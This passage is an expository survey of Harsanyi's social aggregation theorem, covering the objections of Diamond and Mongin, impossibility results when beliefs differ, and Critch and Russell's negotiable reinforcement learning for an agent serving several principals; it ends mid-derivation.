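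Harsanyi's own solution was to compare people directly. An impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being Ann or Bob, with that person's tastes and circumstances. To choose between lotteries from this position, the observer must decide whether being Ann at the concert is better than being Bob there. That judgement puts their utilities in a common unit, and the equal chances give them equal weights. But this route to equal weights depends on a comparison between people that Harsanyi's theorem does not supply. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that their own result is weaker than utilitarianism in that it also allows unequal weights.

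McCarthy and colleagues add that comparisons between people may be necessary earlier in the argument. Harsanyi's completeness axiom requires society to rank every pair of lotteries. If nobody can say whether the concert means more to Ann or to Bob, it is hard to see why society should have a preference about which of them goes. Without this axiom, society could follow unanimous preferences and leave other options unranked.

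Another response is to combine choices instead of utilities. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) describes each person by the probabilities with which they would choose the available options, and combines these linearly to get the planner's choice probabilities. If Ann and Bob would each always take a single concert ticket for themselves, a planner who averages their choices gives it to each with probability one half. The method needs no common scale of utility because it ignores strength of preference, so the result would be the same if Bob cared enormously about the concert and Ann hardly at all.

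### Fair chances

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's social preferences take too little account of fairness. Three ways of distributing concert tickets illustrate the objection. The first two depend on a coin toss, and the third does not. Utilities are measured in a common unit and weighted equally.

| Arrangement | Heads | Tails | Expected utility (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
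| Shared luck | both go | neither goes | 5, 5 |
| Toss | Ann goes | Bob goes | 5, 5 |
| Gift | Ann goes | Ann goes | 10, 0 |

The expected total is 10 in every row, so society is indifferent between all three. Diamond thought tossing a coin better than sending Ann for certain, because the toss gives Bob a chance. But a society that maximises expected utility and is indifferent between sending Ann and sending Bob must also be indifferent between sending Ann for certain and tossing a coin. Diamond therefore rejected the premise that society maximises expected utility.

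Some egalitarians prefer shared luck to the toss because it leaves nobody worse off than anyone else. This preference conflicts with Pareto indifference, since Ann and Bob each face the same odds in both arrangements. A society that dropped expected utility to satisfy Diamond would still have to treat the two arrangements as equally good if it kept Pareto indifference.

A defender of Harsanyi can answer Diamond by describing the outcomes more fully, so that losing a fair toss counts as a different outcome from never having had a chance. If being passed over without a toss lowers Bob's utility by 1, the gift leads to utilities of 10 and −1, with a total of 9, while the toss still has an expected total of 10. Society then prefers the toss, and every premise of the theorem still holds.

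This reply has several problems. If an outcome may include anything about how it came about, we can redescribe almost any pattern of choices so that it maximises expected utility, and the premise excludes very little. Defenders of the reply therefore need a principle about which differences between outcomes may count. The theorem also requires preferences over every lottery on the outcomes, including one that makes "Bob loses a fair toss" certain, which no real arrangement could do. Finally, Pareto indifference prevents society from counting unfairness that is bad for no one, as when Bob does not mind being passed over and is no worse off for it.

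The alternative is to accept Diamond's conclusion and give up expected utility for society. Society could add the square roots of people's expected utilities. The toss then scores √5 + √5, or about 4.5, and the gift scores about 3.2. Selling the ticket scores 4, so society also ranks the toss above the sale, as Ann and Bob do. This rule satisfies all the Pareto conditions, unlike the prioritarian rule that took square roots before averaging.

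But this rule has the strange result that, after every toss, society prefers to toss the coin again. If the coin lands heads, giving Ann the ticket scores 3.2, while tossing again scores 4.5. To hand over the ticket, society must either stick to a plan it no longer prefers or count the chance that Bob has already had. If it counts that chance, the history of the toss becomes part of the outcome, as in the reply Diamond's opponents give.

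### Doing without expected utility

McCarthy and colleagues ask how much of Harsanyi's approach survives if nobody has to maximise expected utility. They start with a single ranking of prospects, where a prospect is a list of the probabilities with which a person reaches each level of welfare. The ranking applies to everybody, so it already includes comparisons between people. It may leave some prospects unranked and may violate any of the expected-utility axioms. Society must satisfy three conditions:

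- Anteriority: society is indifferent between two lotteries if each individual faces the same prospect in both.
- Reduction to Prospects: if everyone is certain to end up at the same level of welfare as everyone else, society ranks lotteries as the single ranking ranks the prospects they offer.
- Two-Stage Anonymity: society does not mind if people exchange places in one branch of a lottery.

Together these conditions determine society's whole ranking. Exchanging Ann and Bob if the coin lands tails turns the gift to Ann into the toss, so by Two-Stage Anonymity society is indifferent between the two. The toss offers each person the same prospect as shared luck, so by Anteriority society is indifferent between those as well. Ann and Bob always fare equally well under shared luck, so by Reduction to Prospects the single ranking determines how shared luck, and therefore each of the other two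 arrangements, compares with any alternative. In general, society ranks a lottery by the prospect of someone who has an equal chance of being each individual.

This rule can favour equality when outcomes are certain. One of McCarthy and colleagues' examples uses a cautious ranking in which each unit of welfare counts in proportion to the square of the probability of reaching it. For four people, the distribution (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 1. The distribution (5, 0, 1, 1) scores 9/16 for the first unit, which three people in four reach, and 1/16 for each of the next four, making 13/16, so the equal distribution ranks higher. But (5, 0, 0, 0) scores 5/16 and (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 4/16, so the single large benefit ranks higher. The last two people fare the same under both options in each comparison, so under a weighted sum, changing their level from 1 to 0 could not reverse the ranking.

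McCarthy and colleagues conclude that the core of Harsanyi's approach has nothing to do with expected utility. However, they show that, under their conditions, a strong Pareto condition is essentially equivalent to the independence axiom for the single ranking. A society with the cautious ranking must therefore sometimes violate that Pareto condition, so defenders of the ranking cannot object that rival rules go against unanimous judgements. The generalisation does not help Diamond either, because society remains indifferent between the toss and the gift whatever the attitude to risk.

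*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019), by the same three researchers, drops comparisons between people instead. It shows that, for a finite population, expected total utility represents society's preferences even without the completeness and continuity axioms. Utilities may then be arrays of numbers rather than single numbers, which allows some goods to be infinitely more important than others. But using total utility does not imply equal treatment, since a sum that gives Bob double weight is the same as an unweighted sum with his utility scale doubled.

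### An AI that serves everyone

Alex Mennen applies the theorem to artificial intelligence in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Mennen argues that an AI serving everyone should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, because otherwise it might choose something that is worse for all of them. He replies to readers who also want the AI to value equality that people's aversion to risk already gives equality some value, and that an extra term for equality could lead the AI to act against everybody's wishes. The prioritarian society that sells the concert ticket makes this mistake. The theorem does not determine the weights, and neither does Mennen's argument. When commenters mentioned the utility monster, an imagined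 being that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else, he answered that the AI could multiply its utility by a small number, but choosing that number requires a moral judgement. Another commenter pointed to negative results about combining the preferences of people with different beliefs. Mennen doubted that these results mattered much, since the AI could estimate the probabilities better than anyone and then consider what people would want if they shared its estimates.

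## Why the theorem fails when beliefs differ

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) uses a duel to show what can happen when they do not. Two men agree to fight to the death, although either could back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to losing, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win.

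If each man is 90 per cent sure that he will win, his expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 from fighting and 0 from staying at home. Both therefore prefer to fight, and the ex ante Pareto condition requires society to prefer the duel too. But the two utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, so a society that weights the men equally prefers to call off the duel, whatever probability it assigns to either man's victory.

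A man with these utilities wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. The two men's chances of winning must add up to 1, so if they agreed on the probabilities, at least one of them would not want to fight.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), written in 1997, Mongin introduced the term "spurious unanimity" for cases in which people share preferences but have different reasons for them. An expected-utility maximiser's reasons for preferring an act are the probabilities she assigns to the states and the utilities she assigns to the outcomes. The duellists disagree about both, and the two disagreements cancel out.

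Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. An international organisation will pay for it if the people of the poor country agree. One group expects the neighbour's goods and customs to replace the old way of life, and welcomes this. The other expects only a little extra traffic, which would make life more convenient and leave the old ways intact. Everyone wants the bridge, but the groups disagree about what it will do and which outcome would be good.

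Mongin thinks this agreement gives the organisation no reason to build the bridge. In his view, an observer who ranks options on society's behalf needs reasons, and a preference alone is not a reason. The observer must therefore look to the individuals' own reasons, which conflict here. That conflict is not a reason against building the bridge either. Similarly, Gilboa and colleagues do not argue that society should stop the duel, only that it should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel. Metschl, in *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, points out that people might insist on their joint choice even when they know their reasons differ.

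Spurious unanimity can also arise when nobody risks death. Suppose Ann and Bob must decide who gets their concert ticket, which is worth 10 to whoever goes and 0 to the other. Ann assigns rain a probability of 0.6 and Bob assigns it 0.3. They could let the weather decide:

| Arrangement | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Total if it rains | Total if it is dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
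| Ann goes if it rains, Bob if it is dry | 6 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Bob goes if it rains, Ann if it is dry | 4 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Both prefer the first arrangement, but an equally weighted society is indifferent, since the total is 10 in every case.

Such cases are common. Suppose Bob's probability of rain is 0.8, so that both he and Ann expect rain. We can still find an event that Bob thinks is more likely than not and Ann thinks is less likely than not. Take a roulette wheel with three quarters of its surface painted red, and let the event be that it rains and the wheel stops on red. Ann gives this a probability of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and Bob gives it 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Both will now prefer that Bob goes if the event occurs and Ann goes if it does not, rather than the reverse. Savage's axioms let us divide events as finely as we like. Mongin therefore concludes that two people will have infinitely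 many spurious agreements if their probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

### Why no set of weights works

With unequal weights, society can share the duellists' preference for the duel. If the first man's weight is 10 and the second man's is 1, society assigns 10 × 1 + 1 × (−5) = 5 to the first man's victory and 10 × (−5) + 1 × 1 = −49 to his defeat. If society is also 95 per cent sure that he will win, the duel has an expected value of 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × (−49) = 2.3, and society prefers that it go ahead. However, the Pareto condition applies to every pair of acts, and weights and beliefs that satisfy it for the duel will violate it for other pairs.

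Suppose Ann's and Bob's probabilities of rain are again 0.6 and 0.3, and there is one prize that only Ann cares about and another that only Bob cares about. Ann would rather win her prize if it rains than if it is dry, and Bob does not mind which. By strong Pareto, society must share Ann's preference, so if her prize is worth the same to society in any weather, society's probability of rain must be above one half. But Bob would rather win his prize if it is dry, and Ann does not mind, so by the same reasoning society's probability of rain must be below one half.

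#### The derivation

Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives a general proof for acts that yield a lottery with known odds in each state, as in Anscombe and Aumann's framework. In the two-person version, persons 1 and 2 have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and utility functions u₁ and u₂, and society has p₀ and u₀. Vᵢ(f) is the expected utility of act f, calculated from pᵢ and uᵢ.

**Step 1.** People who disagree about the states still agree on the odds of the lotteries, so we can mix acts just as we mixed lotteries in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem. By the same argument, Pareto indifference implies that there are numbers a₁, a₂ and b such that, for every act f,

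V₀(f) = a₁V₁(f) + a₂V₂(f) + b.

**Step 2.** Hold the outcomes fixed in every state except s, and let the outcome x in state s vary. The other states then contribute only a constant, so

p₀(s)u₀(x) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + a₂p₂(s)u₂(x) + c(s),

where c(s) does not depend on x.

**Step 3.** Add up these equations over all the states. Each set of probabilities adds up to 1, which leaves

u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + c,

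where c is the sum of the numbers c(s).

**Step 4.** Substitute this expression for u₀(x) into the equation in step 2 and rearrange it. For every state s and outcome x,

a₁[p₀(s) − p₁(s)]u₁(x) + a₂[p₀(s) − p₂(s)]u₂(x) + [c·p₀(s) − c(s)] = 0.

**Step 5.** Assume that u₁, u₂ and the constant function 1 are linearly independent. This means that a weighted sum of the three can be zero for every outcome only if all three coefficients are zero. Therefore, for every state s,

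a₁[p₀(s) − p₁(s)] = 0 and a₂[p₀(s) − p₂(s)] = 0.

If both weights are nonzero, p₁ and p₂ must both equal p₀.

So if the two people have different beliefs, at least one weight is zero. Both weights can be zero only if society is indifferent between all acts, which Mongin rules out by assumption. Suppose a₂ is zero. Society then has person 1's beliefs, and its utility function is a rescaling of hers. If a₁ is positive, society's preferences match hers in every choice. Mongin calls such a person an overall dictator, but the term means only that the preferences match, not that she has power over anyone.

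If a₁ is negative, society shares her beliefs but has the opposite tastes. Pareto indifference allows this, but weak Pareto rules it out. Strong Pareto also rules out dictatorship, so no society can satisfy the conditions if they include strong Pareto.

#### What the derivation assumes about tastes

For two people, the independence assumption means that each prefers some outcomes to others, and that neither's utility function is a rescaling of the other's, with or without reversing it. The duellists satisfy this assumption because each places calling off the duel between their own victory and their own death, but much closer to victory.

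If the assumption fails, society may be able to respect both people. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same utilities and disagree only about the weather. Society can then adopt their utilities and the average of their probabilities of rain, 0.45. It will satisfy every Pareto condition, because society's expected utility for any act is the average of Ann's and Bob's.

A stranger solution exists if Bob's utilities are the negative of Ann's. With a weight of 3 for Ann and 1 for Bob, the multiplier on Ann's utility is 3 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.5 if it rains and 3 × 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.5 if it stays dry. Society therefore has Ann's tastes but assigns rain a probability of 1.5/2 = 0.75, which is higher than either person's.

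For larger groups, the independence assumption is equivalent to the condition of independent prospects, which also made Harsanyi's weights unique. The same derivation then shows that everyone with a nonzero weight must share society's probabilities exactly. If Cleo has the same beliefs as Ann, society can give weight to both, but it must still ignore Bob. In a country where no two people have exactly the same beliefs, society can give weight to only one person, however small the differences.

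### Two impossibility theorems

Economists reached this conclusion in stages. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied procedures that combine the beliefs and utility functions of a group's members into those of the group. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also required that the group respect unanimous beliefs and that its decisions always be Pareto optimal. They proved that only dictatorial procedures for combining beliefs meet these requirements.

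The most obvious procedure of this kind is to average the members' probabilities and average their utilities. Metschl shows how it fails, with an example adapted from one that Howard Raiffa published in 1968. Alice and Bob must choose between options x and y, and there are two states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's probabilities | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Alice's utility for x | 10 | 3 | 4.4 |
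| Alice's utility for y | 1 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Bob's probabilities | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Bob's utility for x | 2 | 9 | 4.1 |
| Bob's utility for y | 9 | 2 | 6.9 |
| Average probabilities | 0.45 | 0.55 | |
| Average utility for x | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Average utility for y | 5 | 4 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer y, but a group that uses the averages chooses x. Combining the probabilities differently would not change the group's choice, since x has the higher average utility in both states. Gilboa and colleagues report that Raiffa himself thought the averages gave the right answer and that the group should overrule its members.

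Hylland and Zeckhauser require the group to respect unanimous beliefs, but Mongin describes a case in which agreement about a probability is misleading. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white and the rest are black, look at it in private and put it back. An observer who knows this asks each person separately how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Someone who has drawn a white ball knows that the number is even only if the other person has drawn one too, so she answers 0.1. Someone who has drawn a black ball answers 0.9. If both answer 0.1, the observer can infer that both balls were white. The number is then certainly even, so the observer would be badly wrong to adopt the unanimous figure of 0.1.

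In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) proved an impossibility result assuming only that society and its members all have preferences of Savage's kind, that society satisfies a Pareto condition, and that the members differ enough from one another. He did not require society to respect unanimous beliefs or to combine beliefs and values separately.

Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem concerns a procedure that must work for every possible list of beliefs and utilities, which leaves open the possibility that the procedure fails only for unusual lists that a real group would never produce. Mongin's theorem rules this out because, like Harsanyi's, it concerns a single set of preferences, and it applies to any group whose members are diverse enough.

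The 1995 theorem measures diversity by the independence of the members' utilities, as in the derivation above, or of their probabilities. Probabilities are independent if nobody's are a weighted combination of other people's. Mongin later proved parallel results in Anscombe and Aumann's framework:

| What is independent | Society under weak Pareto | Society under strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| The members' probabilities | has one member's utility function | is possible only if all members' utility functions are rescalings of one another, perhaps reversed |
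| The members' utilities | has one member's probabilities | is possible only if all members have the same probabilities |
| Both | has one member's preferences in full | is impossible |

According to Baccelli and Pivato (2020) in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, the theorem indirectly challenges the moral relevance of Harsanyi's result. It also casts doubt on economists' common practice of judging institutions such as financial markets by the ex ante Pareto condition.

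### Letting the value of an outcome depend on the state

A society that ranks acts by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities satisfies every Pareto condition if the weights are positive, even when beliefs differ. The drawback, as the proof of Harsanyi's theorem showed, is that the probabilities no longer factor out of the sum. With equal weights for Ann and Bob, an outcome contributes

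0.6 × U(Ann) + 0.3 × U(Bob) if it rains, and

0.4 × U(Ann) + 0.7 × U(Bob) if it is dry.

Ann's utility counts twice as much as Bob's when it rains and four sevenths as much when it is dry, so society values the same outcome differently depending on the weather. Economists call this state-dependent utility. Weights that shift in a similar way are the basis of negotiable reinforcement learning, an account of how a machine should act for parties with different beliefs.

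State-dependent utility is often reasonable for an individual. A person may value money differently depending on whether she will live or die, and insurance theorists regularly allow for this. Society's utility, however, depends on the state only because Ann and Bob have different beliefs. Ann enjoys the concert just as much whether or not it rains, but her utility counts for more in the rain because she thought rain more likely than Bob did.

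Mongin examined whether state-dependent utility resolves the paradox. It easily does if utility can vary with the state in any way, but society then has no definite beliefs. We could read the contribution in the rain as a probability of 0.45 multiplied by one utility function, or as a probability of 0.9 multiplied by another half as large, and society's choices would be the same. Mongin considered this unacceptable because Bayesian decision theory is supposed to identify a rational agent's probabilities.

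He therefore tried a stricter theory, which Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind had published in 1983. It uses each person's actual preferences and also the preferences they would have if the states had certain stipulated probabilities. These hypothetical preferences show how much an outcome is worth to the person in each state, and we can then work out the person's real probabilities from their actual preferences.

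If society must respect unanimity in both kinds of preference, much of the impossibility returns. Mongin proved that with two people, in each state, either society's probability is the same as one of theirs, or all three utility functions (theirs and society's) are the same apart from rescaling. With three people, society has more freedom if their utilities are not independent. In one of Mongin's examples, each person rules out a different one of three states and thinks the other two equally likely. A society that gives each state a probability of one third satisfies Pareto indifference for both kinds of preference without copying anyone's beliefs or tastes.

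### Weaker standards of rationality

Savage's axioms are demanding, and people often violate them. Perhaps society could respect its members' agreements if it, or they, only had to satisfy weaker axioms. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, tested this idea for a wide class of preferences. These preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must satisfy the independence axiom for lotteries with known odds. They must also respect dominance, which means that one act is better than another if its outcome is better in some state and at least as good in every other. People need not assign a single probability to each state. A cautious person, for example, might consider a range of probabilities and judge each act by its lowest expected utility over that range.

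Zuber proved that, under independent prospects and strong Pareto, society's preferences can belong to this class only if all individuals maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs. Weakening the standard therefore makes the problem worse in one respect, because cautious people cause a conflict even if their beliefs are identical.

Suppose Ann and Bob both think the probability of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6, and both judge an option by its lowest expected utility over that range. They can have one good concert ticket, worth 10 to either of them, which goes to Ann if it rains and to Bob if it is dry. Each values this option at 0.4 × 10 = 4. They can instead have two poor seats, worth 4.5 to each of them in any weather, so both prefer the seats. But if society weights their utilities equally, the ticket yields a total of 10 and the seats a total of 9 whether or not it rains, so by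 dominance society must prefer the ticket. If the weights are unequal, we can create the same conflict by adjusting the prizes.

Zuber's proof compares two ways of valuing an act. The Pareto condition lets us find the act's value for each person and then combine those values across people. Dominance lets us find the social value of the outcome in each state and then combine those values across states. Both methods must rank all acts the same way, and Zuber shows that this is possible only if both are weighted sums and everyone has the same probabilities.

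Zuber considers several ways to avoid the impossibility. Society could give up dominance, or settle for weak Pareto and allow a dictator. It could also respect only some unanimous preferences, as Gilboa and colleagues propose. If everyone has the same tastes, society can sometimes combine their beliefs, but Zuber thinks this assumption is restrictive. Letting social utility depend on the state does not help if the individuals do not maximise expected utility.

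#### Sets of probabilities

Another approach is to let people leave some pairs of acts unranked. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, a person has a set of probabilities and prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos, Brian Hill and Jean-Marc Tallon applied this model to society in *Robust social decisions* (2016).

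Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, restates their theorem and gives a simpler proof of its main part. If prospects are independent and society respects unanimous preferences, then society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and society's set of probabilities must lie in the overlap of the probability sets of all individuals with positive weight.

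Suppose Ann's probabilities of rain run from 0.5 to 0.7 and Bob's from 0.3 to 0.6. Society's probabilities must then lie between 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose they also included 0.65, and consider a choice that affects only Bob, between a certain gain of 0.62 and a gain of 1 if it rains. Bob is sure to prefer the certain gain, since he thinks the chance of rain is 0.6 at most. Society would not share that preference, because at a probability of 0.65 it would value the bet more highly.

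A probability in the overlap never causes this problem. If Ann and Bob both prefer an act, each prefers it under that probability, and so does a society that uses it. In the duel, if each man thinks his chance of winning is between 85 and 95 per cent, their sets of probabilities do not overlap and society must ignore one of them. The sets would overlap if each man also took seriously a 50 per cent chance of winning. But at those odds each expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, so neither would have a settled preference for fighting, and society would have no agreement to respect.

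#### Degrees of plausibility

In Bewley's model, a probability is either in a person's set or outside it. Nakamura's theorem, first released in August 2025, allows for degrees. Each person has a function c that assigns a number of zero or more to every probability distribution p over the states. Smaller numbers mean greater plausibility, and at least one distribution must score zero. The person ranks act f at least as high as act g if, for every p,

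(expected utility of f under p) + c(p) ≥ (expected utility of g under p).

The less plausible a distribution is, the more it must favour g to block the preference, and a highly plausible one can block it by favouring g only slightly. Bewley's model is the special case in which c(p) is zero for the distributions in the set and infinite for the rest.

The theorem has four main assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, and utilities have no upper or lower limit.
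- Society and all the individuals have preferences of this kind.
- The individuals have independent prospects.
- Society ranks f at least as high as g whenever every individual does.

Nakamura proves that society's utility function is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, with no negative weights, plus a constant. If person i has weight aᵢ, society's plausibility function must also satisfy c₀(p) ≥ aᵢcᵢ(p) for every individual i and every distribution p. Since c₀ has to be zero somewhere, everyone with positive weight must give a score of zero to the same distribution, which means they must agree on at least one most plausible distribution.

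This condition is harder to satisfy than the overlap condition. Suppose Ann's score for a probability of rain p is (p − 0.50)² and Bob's is (p − 0.51)². They regard almost the same probabilities as plausible, but Ann's score is zero only at 0.50 and Bob's only at 0.51, so society must give one of them a weight of zero.

The conflict in this example is slight. Suppose society drops the rule that some distribution must score zero, gives Ann and Bob weights of one half each, and uses the average of their plausibility scores. It then respects all their unanimous preferences. The average is lowest at p = 0.505, where it is 0.000025, so society sometimes ranks an act as high as another that is better in every state, but only if the difference in social utility is no more than 0.000025. If society could accept this violation, it would not have to ignore either Ann or Bob.

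Preferences in Nakamura's model can leave acts unranked and can violate transitivity. He argues this is appropriate for a society whose members have such preferences themselves. If we require society's preferences to be transitive, they must fit Bewley's model, and every probability in society's set must be among those that each person with positive weight finds most plausible.

He also shows that the same restrictions on society follow from a much weaker principle than Pareto, which he calls liberalism. It requires society to follow an individual's preference between certain acts that matter only to that individual, such as acts affecting the colour of the person's shirts. The bets on Ann's and Bob's private prizes were of this kind, since only one person had a stake in each bet and there were no opposed tastes to cancel out a difference in belief. A society with one set of beliefs runs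 into the conflict even without spurious unanimity, when it defers to each person about that person's own affairs.

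## Negotiable reinforcement learning: keeping unanimity and letting priorities shift

Mongin's impossibility theorems apply to a society that has its own probabilities and values an outcome the same way in every state. A machine with several owners doesn't have to meet these conditions. If the owners only want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that can't be made better for one owner without making it worse for another, the machine can serve each owner's interests as judged by that owner's own beliefs.

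In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Andrew Critch, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, derived the rule that such a policy must follow. He and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell restated it as a generalisation of Harsanyi's theorem in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). A third version, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018), adds an experiment with a simulated agent on a grid.

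All three papers start with two principals, who may be people, companies or states, considering whether to acquire one agent to act for both. Critch's examples are a couple buying a domestic robot and two nations deciding whether to share a very powerful AI system. If the parties cannot agree on a policy, each may get its own machine, and for the nations this could start an arms race that leaves both with less time to make their systems safe. Critch therefore wants joint ownership to look attractive to the principals when they decide whether to cooperate. At that point each can judge a policy only by their own beliefs, so the papers use the ex ante standard.

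The principals choose the whole policy in advance and do not intervene afterwards. The papers assume that both principals know the policy and each other's priors, and that each has already taken the other's opinion into account and still disagrees.

### The agent's task as each principal sees it

The papers describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each of a fixed number of steps, the agent receives an observation that depends on the state of the world, and then acts. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. Since the agent never sees the state itself, a good policy may need to use the whole history of observations and actions.

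Each principal has a POMDP of their own. The two must share some parts and may differ in the rest:

| Shared by both principals | Particular to each principal |
|---|---|
| the actions open to the agent | the possible states of the world |
| the observations it might receive | the probabilities of the first state |
| the number of steps | the probabilities of later states, given the action |
| | the probabilities of each observation, given the state |
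| | the utility of each sequence of states |

Critch and Russell call two POMDPs compatible if they have the same actions, observations and number of time steps, so that any policy for one is also a policy for the other. The principals can describe the world using different sets of states. Utility depends on the whole sequence of states and need not be a sum of rewards collected at each step, so a principal can care whether the agent keeps a promise at step ten that it made at step one.

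Let π be the policy and hᵢ the history at step i, meaning all observations up to that step and all actions before it. Principal j gives a complete course of events the probability

Pⱼ(s₁) × the product over all steps i of Pⱼ(oᵢ | sᵢ) × π(aᵢ | hᵢ) × Pⱼ(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ),

where s, o and a are states, observations and actions. The factor π(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the same for both principals. They agree on what the agent would do after any given history, and disagree only about how the world works. Principal j's expected utility from the policy, written Eⱼ[Uⱼ; π], is the average of Uⱼ over all courses of events, weighted by these probabilities.

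### Dividing a cake

Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and their robot will divide it. Each has a utility of 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for all of it. Neither cares about the colour of the cake, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it is red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. The robot will see the colour before it acts. (In two of the papers, Alice and Bob disagree about the colour that the robot's sensors will report. The calculations are the same.)

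Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 by her own beliefs, and Bob also expects 27 by his. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Both therefore prefer the policy that depends on the colour, even though they are risk-averse about cake and would value a fair coin toss for the whole cake at only 15.

The policy works as a bet, which Critch and Russell compare to two people staking $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither would base any other decision on the answer, but once they have bet, whoever holds the money needs to know it.

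#### Why no fixed weights produce this policy

Suppose instead that the robot looks at the cake and then maximises r times Alice's utility plus (1 − r) times Bob's, with the same r for either colour. The three possible actions score as follows:

| Action | Score, whatever the colour |
|---|---|
| All to Alice | 30r |
| Split | 20r + 20(1 − r) = 20 |
| All to Bob | 30(1 − r) |

The robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red only if 30r is at least 20, which means r must be at least 2/3. It gives Bob the whole cake when it is green only if r is at most 1/3, so no value of r meets both conditions.

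Critch and Russell also prove that every rule of this kind gives at least one principal less than 27. If r is below 1/3, Bob always gets the cake and Alice expects 0. If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake and both expect 20. At exactly 1/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob. The robot could let the colour break the tie, but Alice would still never get more than half, so she expects at most 20. If r is 2/3 or more, the results are the same with Alice and Bob swapped.

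Giving the robot different beliefs would not help. It has already seen the colour when it acts, so its prior probability of red does not affect the scores. Averaging Alice's and Bob's probabilities, or combining them in any other way, leads to the same failure.

#### Fixed weights on the original expectations

Fixed weights do work if they apply to Alice's and Bob's initial expectations. If each weight is one half, the colour-dependent policy scores ½ × 27 + ½ × 27 = 27, compared with 20 for always splitting.

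To see what these weights imply after the robot has seen a red cake, write out Alice's original expectation: 0.9 times her utility if the cake is red, plus 0.1 times her utility if it is green. What the robot does with a red cake affects only the first term. For Bob, the corresponding term has a factor of 0.1. The robot's options after seeing red are therefore:

| Action after red | Alice's part | Bob's part | Score |
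|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | ½ × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Split | ½ × 0.9 × 20 = 9 | ½ × 0.1 × 20 = 1 | 10 |
| All to Bob | 0 | ½ × 0.1 × 30 = 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the cake is red, the robot gives it to Alice, whose utility then counts nine times as much as Bob's because she thought red nine times as likely as he did. If the cake is green, their weights swap and Bob gets it. This shift follows from adding their original expected utilities, so it needs no separate rule to reward accurate predictions.

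### Deriving the general rule

The theorem extends this calculation to any number of steps. It also holds for more than two principals, with essentially the same proof.

**Step 1: a weighted sum.** The agent can choose between two policies at random before it starts, using odds that both principals accept. The set of attainable pairs of expected utilities is therefore convex, and by the supporting-line argument from the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem, a policy π is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises

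w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π]

for some weights w₁ and w₂ that are not negative and add up to 1. (The case of a zero weight needs a qualification, given below.)

The second step is to imagine a coin that comes up 1 with probability w₁ and 2 with probability w₂. If it comes up i, the world behaves as principal i believes, and the agent's utility is Uᵢ. The agent never sees the coin. This is a single POMDP, and the agent's expected utility in it equals the weighted sum from step 1. A policy is therefore Pareto-optimal for the two principals if and only if it is optimal in this POMDP.

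**Step 3: Bellman's principle.** For a single POMDP, we can find an optimal policy by working backwards. At the last step, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility given the history. At the step before, it does the same, assuming it will act optimally at the last step, and so on back to the start. The mathematician Richard Bellman stated this principle in the 1950s. It lets us judge the choice after one history without considering what the agent would have done after another.

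**Step 4: Bayes' rule.** Let Lⱼ(h) be the probability that principal j's prior assigned to the observations in history h, given the agent's actions. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin came up j, given the history, is

wⱼLⱼ(h) / [w₁L₁(h) + w₂L₂(h)].

The agent's expected utility from choosing action α is the average of E₁[U₁ | h, α] and E₂[U₂ | h, α], weighted by these two probabilities. Here Eⱼ[Uⱼ | h, α] is what principal j would expect after updating their own beliefs on the history. The denominator is the same for every action, so we can drop it. After each history h, the agent must choose the α that maximises

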